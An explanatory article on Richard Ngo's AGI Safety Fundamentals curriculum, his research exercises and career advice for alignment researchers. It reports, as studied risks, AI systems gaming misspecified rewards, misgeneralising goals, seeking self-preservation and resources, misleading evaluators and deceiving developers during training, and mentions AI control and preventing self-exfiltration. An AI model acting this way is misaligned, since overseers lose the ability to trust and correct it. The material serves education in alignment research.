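# Richard Ngo's AGI Safety Fundamentals course and his career advice for alignment researchers

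## How the AGI Safety Fundamentals course began and how it was run

AGI Safety Fundamentals is a reading and discussion course about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It began in January 2021 with two groups of five people and opened to applicants worldwide that summer. Its organisers later renamed it AI Safety Fundamentals. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, designed its curriculum on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want them to. He also published a set of research exercises and widely read career advice for people who wanted to work on that problem.

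Ngo grew up in Vietnam and New Zealand, studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford and took a master's degree in machine learning at Cambridge. He then worked as a research engineer on DeepMind's AGI safety team, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him in late 2022. After DeepMind he spent a year on a Cambridge PhD about the analogy between the development of AI and the evolution of human intelligence. He dropped it in 2021 to work on governance at OpenAI. He resigned in November 2024, telling colleagues that he planned to do mostly independent research, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*. He is now an independent researcher. He studies how smaller agents combine into larger ones, according to *Richard Ngo*, his profile at MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers.

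The "AGI" in the course's name stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Ngo does not consider this definition precise. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a March 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, he said the term points to something researchers do not yet understand in mechanistic detail. He compared it to the idea of energy at the start of the industrial revolution, since people exploited energy long before they could define it.

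In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Ngo began his case for alignment with AI systems that do well at tasks nobody trained them for, such as running a company. He thought they would plausibly do this by modelling the world and working out which actions lead to which outcomes. The more powerful that reasoning becomes, the more it matters that the systems aim at exactly the outcomes people want, because a novel plan may include deceiving or harming people. He worried less about systems that mostly copy their training data, since they stay roughly within what people expect. On this view, the seriousness of the problem depends on how capable the systems that reason about outcomes become, and Ngo saw no particular point at which their progress must stop.

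### The reading group that lost its beginners

In 2020, newcomers who asked how to learn about alignment were usually told to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, or to talk to researchers. Neither worked well. The forum's posts were not arranged for teaching, and beginners could not tell the important ones from half-formed ideas, so each reader had to build a picture of the field from scratch. Talking to newcomers took up researchers' time, since they had to explain the same basic concepts repeatedly. These conversations also favoured confident people over those who feared looking foolish in front of an expert.

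At the time, the only regular activity for people in Cambridge interested in AI safety was a discussion group, whose members read a paper or blog post and met to talk about it. Nobody had decided whether members needed technical knowledge of machine learning. Keen newcomers came, could not follow the discussion and did not return, while experienced members went over first principles instead of learning anything new. Even the regulars had large gaps in their knowledge, and the gaps differed from person to person.

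Dewi Erwan, who worked at the effective altruism group EA Cambridge, discussed this with Ngo in November 2020. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members had come to see AI as one of the most pressing risks.) Ngo offered to put together a curriculum. The original aim seems to have been something like an induction course for the reading group.

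Ngo had his own reasons for taking this on. When he entered the field, he found the thinking there less clear than he had expected, and in 2020 he wrote a long report, *AGI Safety from First Principles*, to set out the case for concern more carefully. He told AXRP that short, accessible and convincing explanations for people who already knew machine learning were scarce because writing them had been nobody's job. The course extended this effort from one text to a reading list. It was also field-building, meaning work that brings people, skills and institutions into a research field, although the Cambridge organisers were at first mostly trying to fix a local problem.

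### From ten group leaders to an open course

Erwan and Ngo first invited leaders of local AI safety groups around the world to try the first curriculum, who could give feedback and then lead discussion groups themselves. Ten signed up. From January to March 2021, Ngo led five of them in seven weeks of discussion, and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whose papers appear on later versions of the reading list, led the other five.

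Ngo revised the curriculum heavily after the pilot. Erwan had been preparing a larger version of the course for Cambridge, but the pandemic moved it online. In late May, EA Cambridge opened applications to anyone. Erwan expected about 50 applicants, but well over 200 people applied (the organisers have given totals of 230, 258 and 268), partly, he thought, because lockdowns had left many people looking for something to do online. The organisers recruited 28 facilitators to lead the discussions and accepted 168 participants, as many suitable applicants as the facilitators could take.

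Few of those facilitators were senior researchers. In Erwan's rough classification, 11 had the machine-learning knowledge of a computer science undergraduate, 13 had machine-learning skills but no doctorate, three had a PhD in machine learning and one was an established professional. All had read about AI safety before. EA Cambridge gave them a guide with prompts for each week and offered a one-hour workshop to practise handling a difficult discussion. The course could take so many people in such a small field largely because experts chose the readings and people who knew somewhat more than the participants ran the meetings. Five facilitators led two cohorts each and the rest led one, which works out at 33 cohorts of about five participants.

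The organisers ranked applicants by their estimated knowledge of AI safety, their expertise in machine learning and their career stage. They then formed cohorts of people who had similar rankings and could meet at the same time. Matching people this way makes sense given what had gone wrong in the reading group.

Each week, participants spent around two hours on the core readings and one exercise, then met online with their cohort and its facilitator for 90 minutes. In his notes to the late 2022 version, Ngo told participants that most people find some of the concepts confusing, and that the purpose of the discussion groups was to clear up that confusion. People without a background in machine learning could start with an optional introductory week, which had a lecture and group exercises instead of the small-group discussion. The weekly topics moved from the arguments for concern to proposed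 technical solutions, with a week on governance near the end. Cohorts more interested in policy followed a separate governance reading list for the last three weeks.

After the discussions, participants could spend about ten hours over four weeks on a project on a subject of their choice. Ngo wanted them to go beyond discussing other people's ideas and take a first step towards contributing their own. Researchers also gave five talks over the summer, and a chat program paired up participants who wanted to meet someone outside their cohort.

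Erwan ran most of this without a proper team and afterwards published a long list of his mistakes. The application form asked vague, open questions, so admissions were inconsistent and the organisers probably rejected good candidates who wrote short answers. The scheduling tool caused serious problems for people outside the British time zone. Participants didn't learn the details of the project until around week six, and a talk on how research leads to real-world effects came near the end of the project period, too late to help them choose a project. Some cohorts went well, but a few lost all their participants. For the next round, from January to March 2022, the organisers rewrote the form, set out to recruit a team, offered facilitators a stipend and prepared a full governance course to run alongside the alignment course.

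### Choosing texts instead of writing them

The course was feasible mainly because Ngo built it from existing texts. His curriculum was a sequence of blog posts, papers, book chapters and recorded lectures, often cut down to a few sections, with an estimated reading time beside each. He added short introductions, notes, exercises and discussion prompts. Very little of the core reading was new, though it included parts of his own 2020 report and an introduction to machine learning that he wrote in 2021.

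An earlier project called RAISE had tried to build an AI safety course by producing its own teaching material, and had failed. When Ngo announced the third round in November 2021, RAISE's founder compared the two projects in a comment. The founder wrote that the difference was that the Cambridge team used what other people had written, which made the course vastly easier to produce and let the organisers concentrate on delivery. This surprised the founder, who had looked for the difference in funding, senior staff or time, and who could not explain why nobody around RAISE had thought of using existing material.

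Ngo replied that he was puzzled too, since he had talked to the founder about RAISE at the time and had not thought of it either. The immediate reasons for using existing readings were that EA Cambridge had borrowed its format from the seminar programmes of university effective altruism groups, which used them, and that he had lacked the time to write much himself. But he thought it mattered more to start from a particular group of people with a problem and make the smallest thing that would solve it. He had asked "what would have helped my past self the most". In 2019 he had still been trying to understand the field, and it had not been natural for him to think about explaining it to others.

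Both explanations are plausible, but a comparison of only two projects is weak evidence for either, and timing probably helped the later one. About seven in ten of the dated core readings in the November 2021 curriculum had appeared in 2019 or later, so someone compiling a course in 2018 would have had much less to choose from. The Cambridge course also had an organisation ready to run it and far more applicants than it could take.

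Curating also let Ngo change the list quickly. Under the same announcement, someone who had taken the course earlier that year pointed out that the new version took for granted that an AGI would have large-scale goals. This reader had assumed the same before the course, and had learned only from one of its readings that such goals were not logically necessary. Ngo agreed that participants should consider the question. He had trouble finding a text on it that satisfied him, then swapped in part of a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.

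Many people already working on alignment had taught themselves from the original sources, and some suspected that any serious newcomer could do the same without a course. One of the organisers later granted that a person willing to do so might well make a successful researcher. But people who teach themselves lose a lot of time assembling a reading list, and may never come across the most important texts. A growing field also needs more people than will find their own way in.

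A second group of critics feared that publicising the idea of AGI would draw people into capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more able whatever their goals. The organisers answered that most applicants said they wanted to work on safety, and that after ChatGPT everyone had heard of AGI anyway. The second answer is reasonable for the later rounds, but only the first could justify opening the course in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The organisers have acknowledged that their answers did not satisfy everyone.

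### The handover to BlueDot Impact

Jamie Bernardi, a former machine-learning engineer, had left his job to do research on safe AI and was working independently in Cambridge when he met Erwan. It had taken him four years to reach the forefront of the field, and he thought others needed a faster route. He began running the courses in 2021 and meant to continue his research alongside them. In *Jamie Bernardi*, an article for his old college's magazine, Bernardi (2023) recalled that demand grew so sharply that the courses took the place of his research. In August 2022 he, Erwan and Will Saunter founded BlueDot Impact, a non-profit, with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation. They explained that they wanted an organisation that could focus solely on the courses, which by then also included one on alternative proteins.

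Ngo initially remained the curriculum's author after the course changed organisation. He was still maintaining it in late 2022, according to a note in the archived copy, and was also working on a sequel called Alignment 201. When BlueDot Impact advertised the February to April 2023 round, it described the content as Ngo's design and kept the format of eight weeks of reading and discussion followed by a four-week project.

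That round seems to have been the last to use his version. BlueDot Impact's *Who we are* reports that the staff had redesigned the alignment course by the end of 2023, and the new curriculum went into use in March 2024. Jones's *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (2024) compares attendance in the March 2024 round with that of "the previous AI alignment course", from early 2023, and describes revisions that BlueDot's own staff were making. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* (2023), the page that preserves the old syllabus, credits Ngo with the original design and sends new readers to the replacement. Ngo's work on the curriculum therefore probably ended in 2023, but none of these documents gives the date of his last revision.

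## What the curriculum and the research exercises asked people to learn

In the version Ngo maintained in late 2022, the first three weeks of the curriculum build the argument that people may well create AGI, that its goals may differ from the ones they intended, and that the result could be a catastrophe. The next three weeks cover technical work that might prevent this, and the seventh covers mathematical theory, governance and careers.

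### The case for concern

The best-known reading in week 1 is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. He argued that, over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computing power had beaten methods that rely on human expertise. Ngo saw a safety problem in this, because people may know less about how a system thinks when they design less of it. Participants also read a summary of a forecast that estimated how much computing power it would take to train a neural network as large as a human brain. The forecast predicted, with wide uncertainty, that this would become feasible in about four decades. Ngo asked groups not to dwell on the forecast, because most of the course did not depend on when AGI would arrive.

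Week 2 is about how such a system could acquire bad goals. Developers often train AI by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and receives a numerical reward for doing well. One danger is reward misspecification (also called outer misalignment), where the reward fails to capture what the developers wanted. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind collected examples. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to place a red block on top of a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, so it flipped the red block over instead.

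A system trained with a correct reward may still learn the wrong goal. The reward shapes the system during training, but when the system acts, it follows whatever motives training has given it, and these may match the reward only in the situations it trained on. This problem is called goal misgeneralization, or inner misalignment. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with an agent that learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. In his notes, Ngo compares this with evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness but produced people who care directly about things that used to correlate with it.

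These problems matter more if most wrong goals are harmful, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014). His argument, known as instrumental convergence, is that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to keep itself running, protect its goals from change and acquire resources.

Week 3 covers how this could end in catastrophe. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon described an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves and progress suddenly speeds up. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought people could lose control of AI before that. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), he described one future in which AI systems pursue measurable targets at the expense of what people care about, and another in which some systems have learned to seek influence for themselves. In another of the week's readings, the machine-learning researcher Jacob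 Steinhardt argued that a misaligned system might deceive its developers during training, so they might not notice the problem before releasing it.

### The proposed remedies

The simplest remedies in the course train AI on human behaviour or judgement. In behavioural cloning, a system copies what people do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the system's behaviour and their ratings determine its reward. Ngo described a trade-off between the two. Copying gives a system the least incentive to misbehave, but makes it hard for the system to exceed human ability. Feedback can reward a good plan that no person would have thought of, but it can also reward the system for manipulating the people who rate it. He pointed out that an agent in a 2017 experiment had already learned behaviour that misled its evaluator.

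Week 5 covers what researchers now call scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they cannot judge unaided. OpenAI researchers, for example, trained a model to summarise the sections of a book and then to summarise the summaries, so that a person could check each step without reading the whole book. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and a single false statement loses the debate. Participants tried a toy version in their weekly meeting. They also read about a serious weakness of debate, that a dishonest debater can hide an error in an argument so complicated that the honest one cannot find it. Ngo told participants that these methods had stronger reasons behind them than those of week 4 but had been tested less on existing problems. He knew of no technique that was strong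 in both respects.

Week 6 covers interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside neural networks. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues traced how small circuits of artificial neurons in an image-recognition network combine simple features into complex ones. Another reading showed how researchers could directly edit a language model's network to change a fact it had learned.

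The last week opened with agent foundations, mathematical research on what it means to be an agent that reasons and acts within the world. Ngo noted that researchers disagreed about how relevant this was to deep learning systems. Participants then read about AI governance and finished with his career advice.

### How the readings changed in a year

The November 2021 version made the same overall argument, but Ngo replaced many of its readings over the following year. In 2021, participants learned about "inner alignment" from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a theoretical 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues about trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective. Many participants in the summer 2021 round finished the course still confused about inner and outer alignment, and a few found the readings too philosophical. This may be why Ngo moved the paper to the optional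 list and replaced it with Langosco's experiments. Readers can understand the agent that ran past the coin without first deciding whether it was searching for ways to achieve an objective.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, one of the main techniques of week 4 in 2021, also became optional reading a year later. In this approach, an AI tries to work out a person's goals while the two act in a shared environment, so the person often does best by helping the AI learn. Ngo's notes suggest it was moved because the argument that it could in principle work even for tasks people cannot evaluate requires an implausibly accurate model of human irrationality.

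Interpretability and agent foundations shared a week in 2021, with two core readings each. By late 2022, interpretability had its own week and five core readings, while agent foundations shared the final week with governance and careers. Governance was also cut from four core readings to two. The revisions moved the course towards research on existing neural networks. In the early 2023 round, governance was the default for week 7 and agent foundations the alternative, according to a participant's notes, *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*.

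The complaint that the readings took an AGI's large-scale goals for granted was less clearly resolved. An earlier Cambridge syllabus seems to have required *Will humans build goal-directed agents?*, since it is still compulsory in *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, which another group adapted from that syllabus. Ngo had made it optional by November 2021, and the Carlsmith report he replaced it with was also optional by late 2022. The core list then included Ngo's 2022 paper on how misaligned goals might arise in deep learning, but no text mainly about whether AGI would have goals. Participants could still discuss that question through a prompt about whether a chess program really has the goal of winning.

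Ngo wrote the sequel, Alignment 201, for people who wanted to follow current research discussions. It required the first curriculum and courses in deep learning and reinforcement learning, or equivalent knowledge. He advised most people to wait until they had considerably more experience than that, because early-career researchers usually gained more from their own engineering or research projects. The sequel had five weeks of common reading on subjects such as interpretability and preventing misgeneralization. Readers then spent two weeks on agent foundations, the science of deep learning, or eliciting latent knowledge from models, and ended with a literature review or a project proposal. Ngo initially intended the curriculum for independent reading and planned to test it with a small group before making it a discussion course. He warned readers not to assume that researchers agreed on which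 directions were useful.

### The 2022 exercises

In February 2022, Ngo published *Alignment research exercises*, a few dozen problems for people who already knew roughly what the course taught. He thought people who wanted to get better at thinking about alignment had trouble knowing where to start. Some problems were standard knowledge in machine learning and others were open research questions. He rated their difficulty from one to three stars, but had not tried to solve them all and warned that the ratings might be well off. He also included some problems whose value he doubted, and told readers to keep asking themselves whether each was useful.

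The main groups of exercises were reward learning, agency, reinforcement learning, neural networks, alignment theory, agent foundations, and evolution and economics. A one-star problem described an old study in which experimenters divided insects into groups and selected for the smaller groups, to see whether the insects would evolve to restrain their breeding. Readers had to predict the result, which was that the insects evolved to eat one another's young. A three-star problem was to rederive proofs from alignment papers, including a proof that seeking power is useful for a wide range of goals.

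Ngo linked answers to many of the problems, but these did not always help. One two-star problem was to explain why cooperative inverse reinforcement learning does not solve alignment. A reader who looked up the answer could not see how it was relevant. The reader's own, simpler answer was that the AI learns only from what a person can show or tell it, which is unlikely to be enough to train a system with superhuman abilities.

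The list of exercises had no separate group for interpretability. A reader suggested picking a type of network whose neurons nobody had investigated and studying them. Ngo replied that he was keen to add interpretability exercises but found this one too broad, because people would not know where to start or how much progress they were making. The reader could not think of a way to break it down. The alignment theory group included a related problem about whether training a network to avoid some kind of thinking would remove it or only make it harder to detect.

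### Learning from one's own successes

In a two-star problem with no linked answer, Ngo asked how supervised learning on successful trajectories relates mathematically to the policy gradient when rewards are 0 or 1. A trajectory is one complete attempt at a task, such as a game or a written answer. If π(τ) is the probability that the system produces trajectory τ, and R(τ) is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then the success rate p is the sum of π(τ)R(τ) over all trajectories.

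The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the system's parameters raises p fastest. Differentiating the sum gives the sum of R(τ)∇π(τ), where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters. Since ∇π = π∇log π, this is an average over the system's own attempts:

∇p = E[R ∇log π]

Failed attempts have R = 0 and add nothing to this average. It therefore equals the share of attempts that succeed, multiplied by the average over the successful ones:

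E[R ∇log π] = p · E[∇log π | success]

The objective of supervised learning on the successes is to raise their average log-probability, so its gradient is E[∇log π | success]. The two methods push the parameters in the same direction and differ only in step length. If a system succeeds once in five attempts, the supervised step is five times as long.

The equivalence holds only while the successes come from the system's current policy. If a trainer collects a batch of successes and keeps training on it, the system changes while the data stay the same, so the two methods' updates differ after the first step. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives an example in which a system chooses at random between two slot-machine arms that pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. The best policy is to always pull the second arm, and repeated policy-gradient steps with fresh data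 would approach it. But the second arm accounts for only 50.5% of the successes in the original data, so a system that imitates them perfectly will pull it 50.5% of the time. This closes only 1% of the gap between the original success rate and the best possible one. The equivalence also fails when a system imitates another system's successes or a person's, because those don't come from its current policy either.

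Training on many questions can also break the match with the policy gradient. The match holds if the trainer pools all the successes. But if the trainer averages the successes for each question separately, so that every question counts equally, the factor p varies between questions and changes the direction of the step as well as its length. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that the system then maximises the average logarithm of its success rates instead of the average success rate. Relative to the policy gradient, a question it gets right 1% of the time counts fifty times as much as one it gets right half the time. They saw no reason to prefer this to the plain success rate. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for the logarithm, and a training method that approximates it outperformed the standard ones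 on every model and task in the paper's experiments.

The derivation also requires rewards of 0 and 1. When rewards can take other values, the policy gradient gives more weight to better attempts, while a trainer who keeps every attempt above a threshold weights them equally. Russo found that a very high threshold can favour erratic actions that occasionally score well over actions with a higher average score. A system that never succeeds learns nothing from either method.

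The result is relevant to the trade-off Ngo described in week 4. Copying people gives a system little incentive to misbehave, but a system that copies its own latest successes is in effect doing reinforcement learning. If some of those successes came from fooling the judge, it will learn to do so.

### Dividing the money from a thousand pairs of shoes

One of the economics problems concerns 2,001 people, of whom 1,000 own a left shoe and 1,001 a right shoe. A pair sells for $10. Readers had to find the core of this game, meaning every way to divide the money so that no group could earn more by trading only among themselves.

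Together the players can sell 1,000 pairs for $10,000. Without any one right-shoe owner, the other 2,000 people still have 1,000 pairs, so they can earn the full $10,000 by themselves. They will leave unless they already receive all of it, so that owner gets nothing. The same is true for every right-shoe owner, so all 1,001 get nothing.

Any left-shoe owner and right-shoe owner could leave and sell a pair for $10, so between them they must already receive at least that much. The right-shoe owner gets nothing, so the left-shoe owner must get at least $10. There are 1,000 left-shoe owners and $10,000 to share, so each gets exactly $10.

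We still need to check that no group can improve on this division. A group can't sell more pairs than it has left shoes, so it can earn at most $10 per left-shoe owner, which its members already receive. This division is therefore the only one in the core.

The answer depends heavily on the one surplus shoe. With 1,000 of each kind, the core would include an even split of $5 each, and economists have criticised the core for this sensitivity. Ngo's next problem was about the Shapley value, which instead pays each player the average amount they add over all the orders in which the group could assemble. Under that rule, the right-shoe owners would get some of the money. The problem is only loosely connected with alignment, though it is close to Ngo's later research on how smaller agents combine into larger ones.

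### Whether people do exercises

LessWrong, a discussion site where many alignment researchers post, featured Ngo's list. A moderator said that exercises are crucial for mastering a topic and passing on knowledge, and was glad that someone had written some for a field as nebulous as alignment. This is a reasonable view of learning in general, but in the course's earlier summer 2021 round, most participants who gave feedback either skipped the weekly exercises or did not find them particularly useful. A minority found them very helpful.

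That feedback came from 83 of the 168 participants, who were probably keener than the rest, so the results for the whole group may have been worse. Participants who skipped the exercises said facilitators had not brought them up in the discussions, which suggests that how the course used the exercises was part of the problem. The 2022 list differed in that some of its problems, like the one about shoes, have definite answers that readers can check themselves. But people who worked through it alone had no weekly meeting, so they had even less reason to finish.

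Later in 2022, Vivek Hebbar, a mentor at MATS, wrote a much shorter set of harder problems for people who wanted to work with him and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In one problem, applicants had to test an alignment proposal against a list of reasons to expect failure. In another, they had to design an AGI that would maximise the amount of diamond in the universe, assuming unlimited computing power. The institute planned to award prizes of around $5,000 for excellent answers.

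## Ngo's career advice and how his views have changed

In 2021 Ngo wrote a post of fairly general career advice, drawn from his time in the effective altruism movement. In May 2023, while working at OpenAI, he published a second post with the advice he most often gave people who asked about careers in AGI safety. He wrote the second post mainly for students and people early in their careers, and assumed they already agreed that AGI safety was where they could have the most impact.

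He told them to choose work mainly by personal fit, meaning work they were really good at and really enjoyed. He thought the difference between a great fit and a mediocre one mattered more than the other differences between most jobs in the field. To find a good fit, he suggested they start a concrete project with quick feedback and see how fast they made progress. With experience, they might become frustrated that everyone else seemed to be missing the point. Ngo thought this could be a sign of ability, because people judge what is normal by their own abilities. An interpretability researcher recognised the feeling, but a few top researchers who read Ngo's draft had never had it. People who misunderstand a field can feel the same frustration, so progress on real projects seems a safer guide.

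Ngo also urged people not to wait for permission. The field was young and small, and if something worthwhile wasn't happening, it was usually because nobody had got around to it. A friend of his had worked at four leading alignment organisations, each time in a job that hadn't existed until she proposed it. Others may find this harder. One reader, about to finish a PhD applying machine learning, saw only tiny employers with few positions and huge, very selective ones.

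### Learning to do research

Ngo thought alignment was mainly short of mentors. He advised people with little research experience to look for the best mentor they could find, for example in a professor's lab or through an internship at an AI company. He thought most of the best researchers did not work on alignment, so the best mentor might not either. But a PhD takes years, and Ngo expected AGI fairly soon, so he advised students to make sure their supervisor would be keen on research relevant to alignment.

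Ngo wanted newcomers to work with neural networks early and regularly. He considered deep learning a much shallower field than physics or mathematics, so people from those fields didn't need to master the theory first, as they often assumed. First-year university mathematics was enough to begin with, and coding ability mattered much more. He recommended training programmes and self-study guides, then replicating published papers and trying to extend their results. He wanted all alignment researchers to learn the ideas in his curriculum eventually, but he advised most people who had already chosen a research career and lacked a machine-learning background to build practical research skills first.

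Ngo warned that most projects and most lines of research would fail. He therefore advised people to identify the basic intuition for why an approach should work, since complicated mathematics or algorithms can hide the lack of one.

### The research directions he recommended

Ngo ranked three research directions highest: scalable oversight, mechanistic interpretability and alignment theory. He liked scalable oversight partly because AI companies might adopt it widely, as they had adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback. Of the scalable oversight methods, he most often recommended debate, which he found easiest to reason about.

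Ngo took seriously the worry that such research would also make AI more capable. In response, he distinguished between a model's ability to produce a good answer, to tell a good answer from a bad one, and to explain to a person what is wrong with the bad one. He thought that helping a model produce answers as good as those it can recognise might be helpful or harmful, but that helping it correctly explain what it can already recognise was definitely progress on alignment.

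Mechanistic interpretability appealed to Ngo because it could move machine learning away from studying only inputs and outputs, and because people could do it outside the big companies. Alignment theory, which includes agent foundations, seemed to him to need exceptional mathematical ability, a deep understanding of machine learning and good philosophical intuitions. He was not optimistic about any particular theory, but thought even partial success could matter a great deal, and pointed out that the movements of the stars had once seemed unrelated to anything on earth.

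He considered three other areas important but less central:

- **Evaluations** measure how dangerous or misaligned a model is. Ngo thought their main purpose was to help people make decisions and coordinate, so they had to be simple enough for non-specialists to run and remain meaningful as AI improved. Measuring alignment looked so difficult that most researchers measured dangerous capabilities instead.
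- **Unrestricted adversarial training** searches for inputs that make a misaligned system misbehave. Ngo expected this to be hard, because producing fake data that fools a model generally takes a much more powerful model.
- **Threat modelling** works out how AGI might cause a catastrophe. He suggested studying how companies were most likely to deploy AGI and which vulnerabilities it could exploit.

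Ngo thought newcomers overrated cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, research that relies on AI systems caring only about their next step, and John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds would tend to form the same high-level concepts. He originally wrote that he had seen compelling critiques of the core intuitions behind these approaches and no compelling defence. A reader checked the two critiques he had linked for natural abstractions and found that both described the core idea as promising and placed the weaknesses elsewhere. In another version of the advice, he says only that newcomers overrate these approaches, which is easier to defend.

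Another reader criticized debate, arguing that it does not solve inner misalignment because nothing in the method ensures that the debaters aim to win, and that nobody could say at what level of capability it would become dangerous. The reply in the discussion was that debate only needs to work for systems able to align their successors. That lowers the standard debate has to meet, but leaves open whether it will fail before systems reach that point.

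### Whether conceptual research needs code or proofs

Ngo's most contested advice to researchers was about conceptual research, alignment work done mainly by argument, which many junior researchers wanted to do. He told them to assume it was useless until it led to code or theorems, and that they would have to write the code or prove the theorems themselves. Senior researchers might be able to think mainly at a high level, because they had intuitions from practical experience. He exempted threat modelling, although he thought most of it was too vague to be useful.

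When a reader asked for counterarguments, Ngo said he expected many people to disagree in the rationalist community, the group around LessWrong that took up the risks of AGI early. He thought they greatly overestimated the value of such research.

The history of the field partly supports those who disagree. The 2019 paper on learned optimisation by Hubinger and colleagues was theoretical, and Langosco's experiments on goal misgeneralization came three years later, from a different group. The concepts were useful before anyone had tested them. Ngo's 2020 report was also an argument without experiments, though it falls under his exception for threat modelling.

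But these are the successes people remember, so they are weak evidence about a typical beginner's chances. Beginners who write code find out quickly when an idea fails, which may take years if they only argue. Ngo's rule is therefore sensible advice about how to start, but too strong as a claim about which research has value.

### Whether governance lacks proposals or public support

Ngo advised people interested in governance research to pick one topic and become an expert on it by writing as well as reading. He listed 24 topics that he thought lacked a world expert on their relevance to AGI. They included tamper-evident records of what AI chips have been used for, ways to stop an AI from copying itself out of a data centre, and how political debate about AI might become polarised. He thought it very plausible that someone with no background could add to what is known about one of these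 topics within six months.

Ngo wanted more concrete proposals and less analysis. He argued that a very successful quantitative model might raise his confidence in a claim from 25% to 75%, a factor of three, whereas one governance plan could be ten or a hundred times as effective as another. A reader asked whether models could help judge the plans. If they can, the comparison is misleading, because a much better plan is only useful to people who can tell it is better.

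The same preference shaped his advice about influencing AI companies. He said that telling them to care more about safety rarely worked, and that people did better when they brought a specific request, the steps needed to carry it out, and a person who had agreed to lead the work. He had less to say about government jobs, which were outside his expertise, but he suggested short master's degrees and policy fellowships as quick ways in.

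Ngo had told people to be more cautious about outreach and political advocacy than about other projects. Alignment had far more supporters than researchers, and he feared that overconfident advocates who knew little about technical details would dominate the discussion. One reader, Peter Park, thought raising public awareness might be among the most useful things people could do, because governance proposals could not succeed without public support. Ngo replied that the main shortage was of good proposals, and that public support would grow anyway as companies released more powerful systems.

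Park did not want to leave this to chance. Some of Ngo's suggestions, such as tracking AI chips worldwide, looked politically infeasible to Park until many more people were worried, and a catastrophe might come first. Another reader, Akash, wanted more of both kinds of work but favoured putting additional effort into raising awareness. He thought fewer people were working on it, and some governance professionals he trusted considered it the higher priority.

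Ngo answered that people underestimated how concrete a proposal had to be. A campaign to make companies pass safety evaluations, for example, needed a solid description of the evaluations. He added that advances in AI had just produced a lot of political will "for free", and that the best anyone had done with it was to propose a deeply flawed six-month pause.

That example backs Ngo's view that preparation is needed, but it does not show that support will arrive in time or be strong enough. Which shortage matters more probably depends on the proposal. Engineers can design a tamper-evident chip without a public campaign, but governments are unlikely to require one worldwide without strong public pressure. The disagreement continued in a 2026 discussion of Ngo's later writing, where one participant quoted the view that political will, not research, was the bottleneck.

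### How the advice has aged

That discussion took place under *What just happened?*, a critical history of alignment research that Ngo began publishing in 2026. The discussion also includes career advice from Sam Marks, who leads the scalable oversight team at the AI company Anthropic. Some of his advice is relevant to what Ngo recommended in 2023.

AI now writes most of the leading companies' code, so being able to write code by hand is probably a weaker qualification than it was. But Ngo also wanted newcomers to learn how to debug experiments and interpret results, and someone still has to judge whether an experiment shows what it seems to show. Marks still recommends practical experience. He thinks many safety researchers should spend time on the systems companies release, partly to get a good sense of how language models generalise.

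Ngo's advice to start quickly has a drawback when nobody experienced is helping. Another participant thought many junior researchers had wasted their time on AI control, which tries to prevent harm from AI systems even if they are misaligned. In this participant's view, small grants and training programmes pushed them to start running experiments within days, when they should perhaps have first spent six weeks reading why more senior researchers had chosen the problem. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that good mentorship is still scarce. Funding has also been short in places. Jan Kulveit said his Prague research group, which studies complex systems, struggled to get funding and keep its staff between 2023 and 2025, though it has grown since.

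Evaluations now look more important, at least as a career, than Ngo's ranking suggested. Marks thought it very unlikely that speeding up one's favourite AI company was the best way to improve the world. He named substantially better options, including the evaluation organisation METR, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, and the safety teams inside AI companies. Another participant thought most of Anthropic's technical staff would have more impact working for an independent or government evaluator. Neither claimed that anyone had solved the problem of measuring alignment, which was one of Ngo's reasons for caution.

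### How alignment research advanced capabilities

In 2023 Ngo cited the wide adoption of reinforcement learning from human feedback as a sign of how influential scalable oversight could be. In 2026 he used the same technique as one of his main examples of what had gone wrong. He argued that the alignment community had planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities but had mostly done the opposite.

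Researchers including Paul Christiano had justified training with human feedback as a step towards scalable oversight. At OpenAI this work led to InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions. John Schulman was working on WebGPT, which could search the internet. Ngo remembers him presenting it as an alignment project, on the grounds that models that could look things up would be more honest. Several alignment researchers joined him. Ngo understands that ChatGPT took much of its code from WebGPT and some of its techniques from InstructGPT. ChatGPT's launch brought many billions of dollars into AI.

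Christiano disputes how much human feedback mattered. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. Ngo replies by citing OpenAI's finding that its raters preferred the output of a small InstructGPT model to that of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger. But OpenAI's original sentence refers only to "GPT-3", and Ngo added in brackets that the larger model had learned from example answers. If it hadn't, the comparison does not address Christiano's point about imitation.

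Ngo found a similar pattern at other companies. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of the debate technique, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and helped persuade it to build large language models. In its first paper, Anthropic described creating a general-purpose language assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly.

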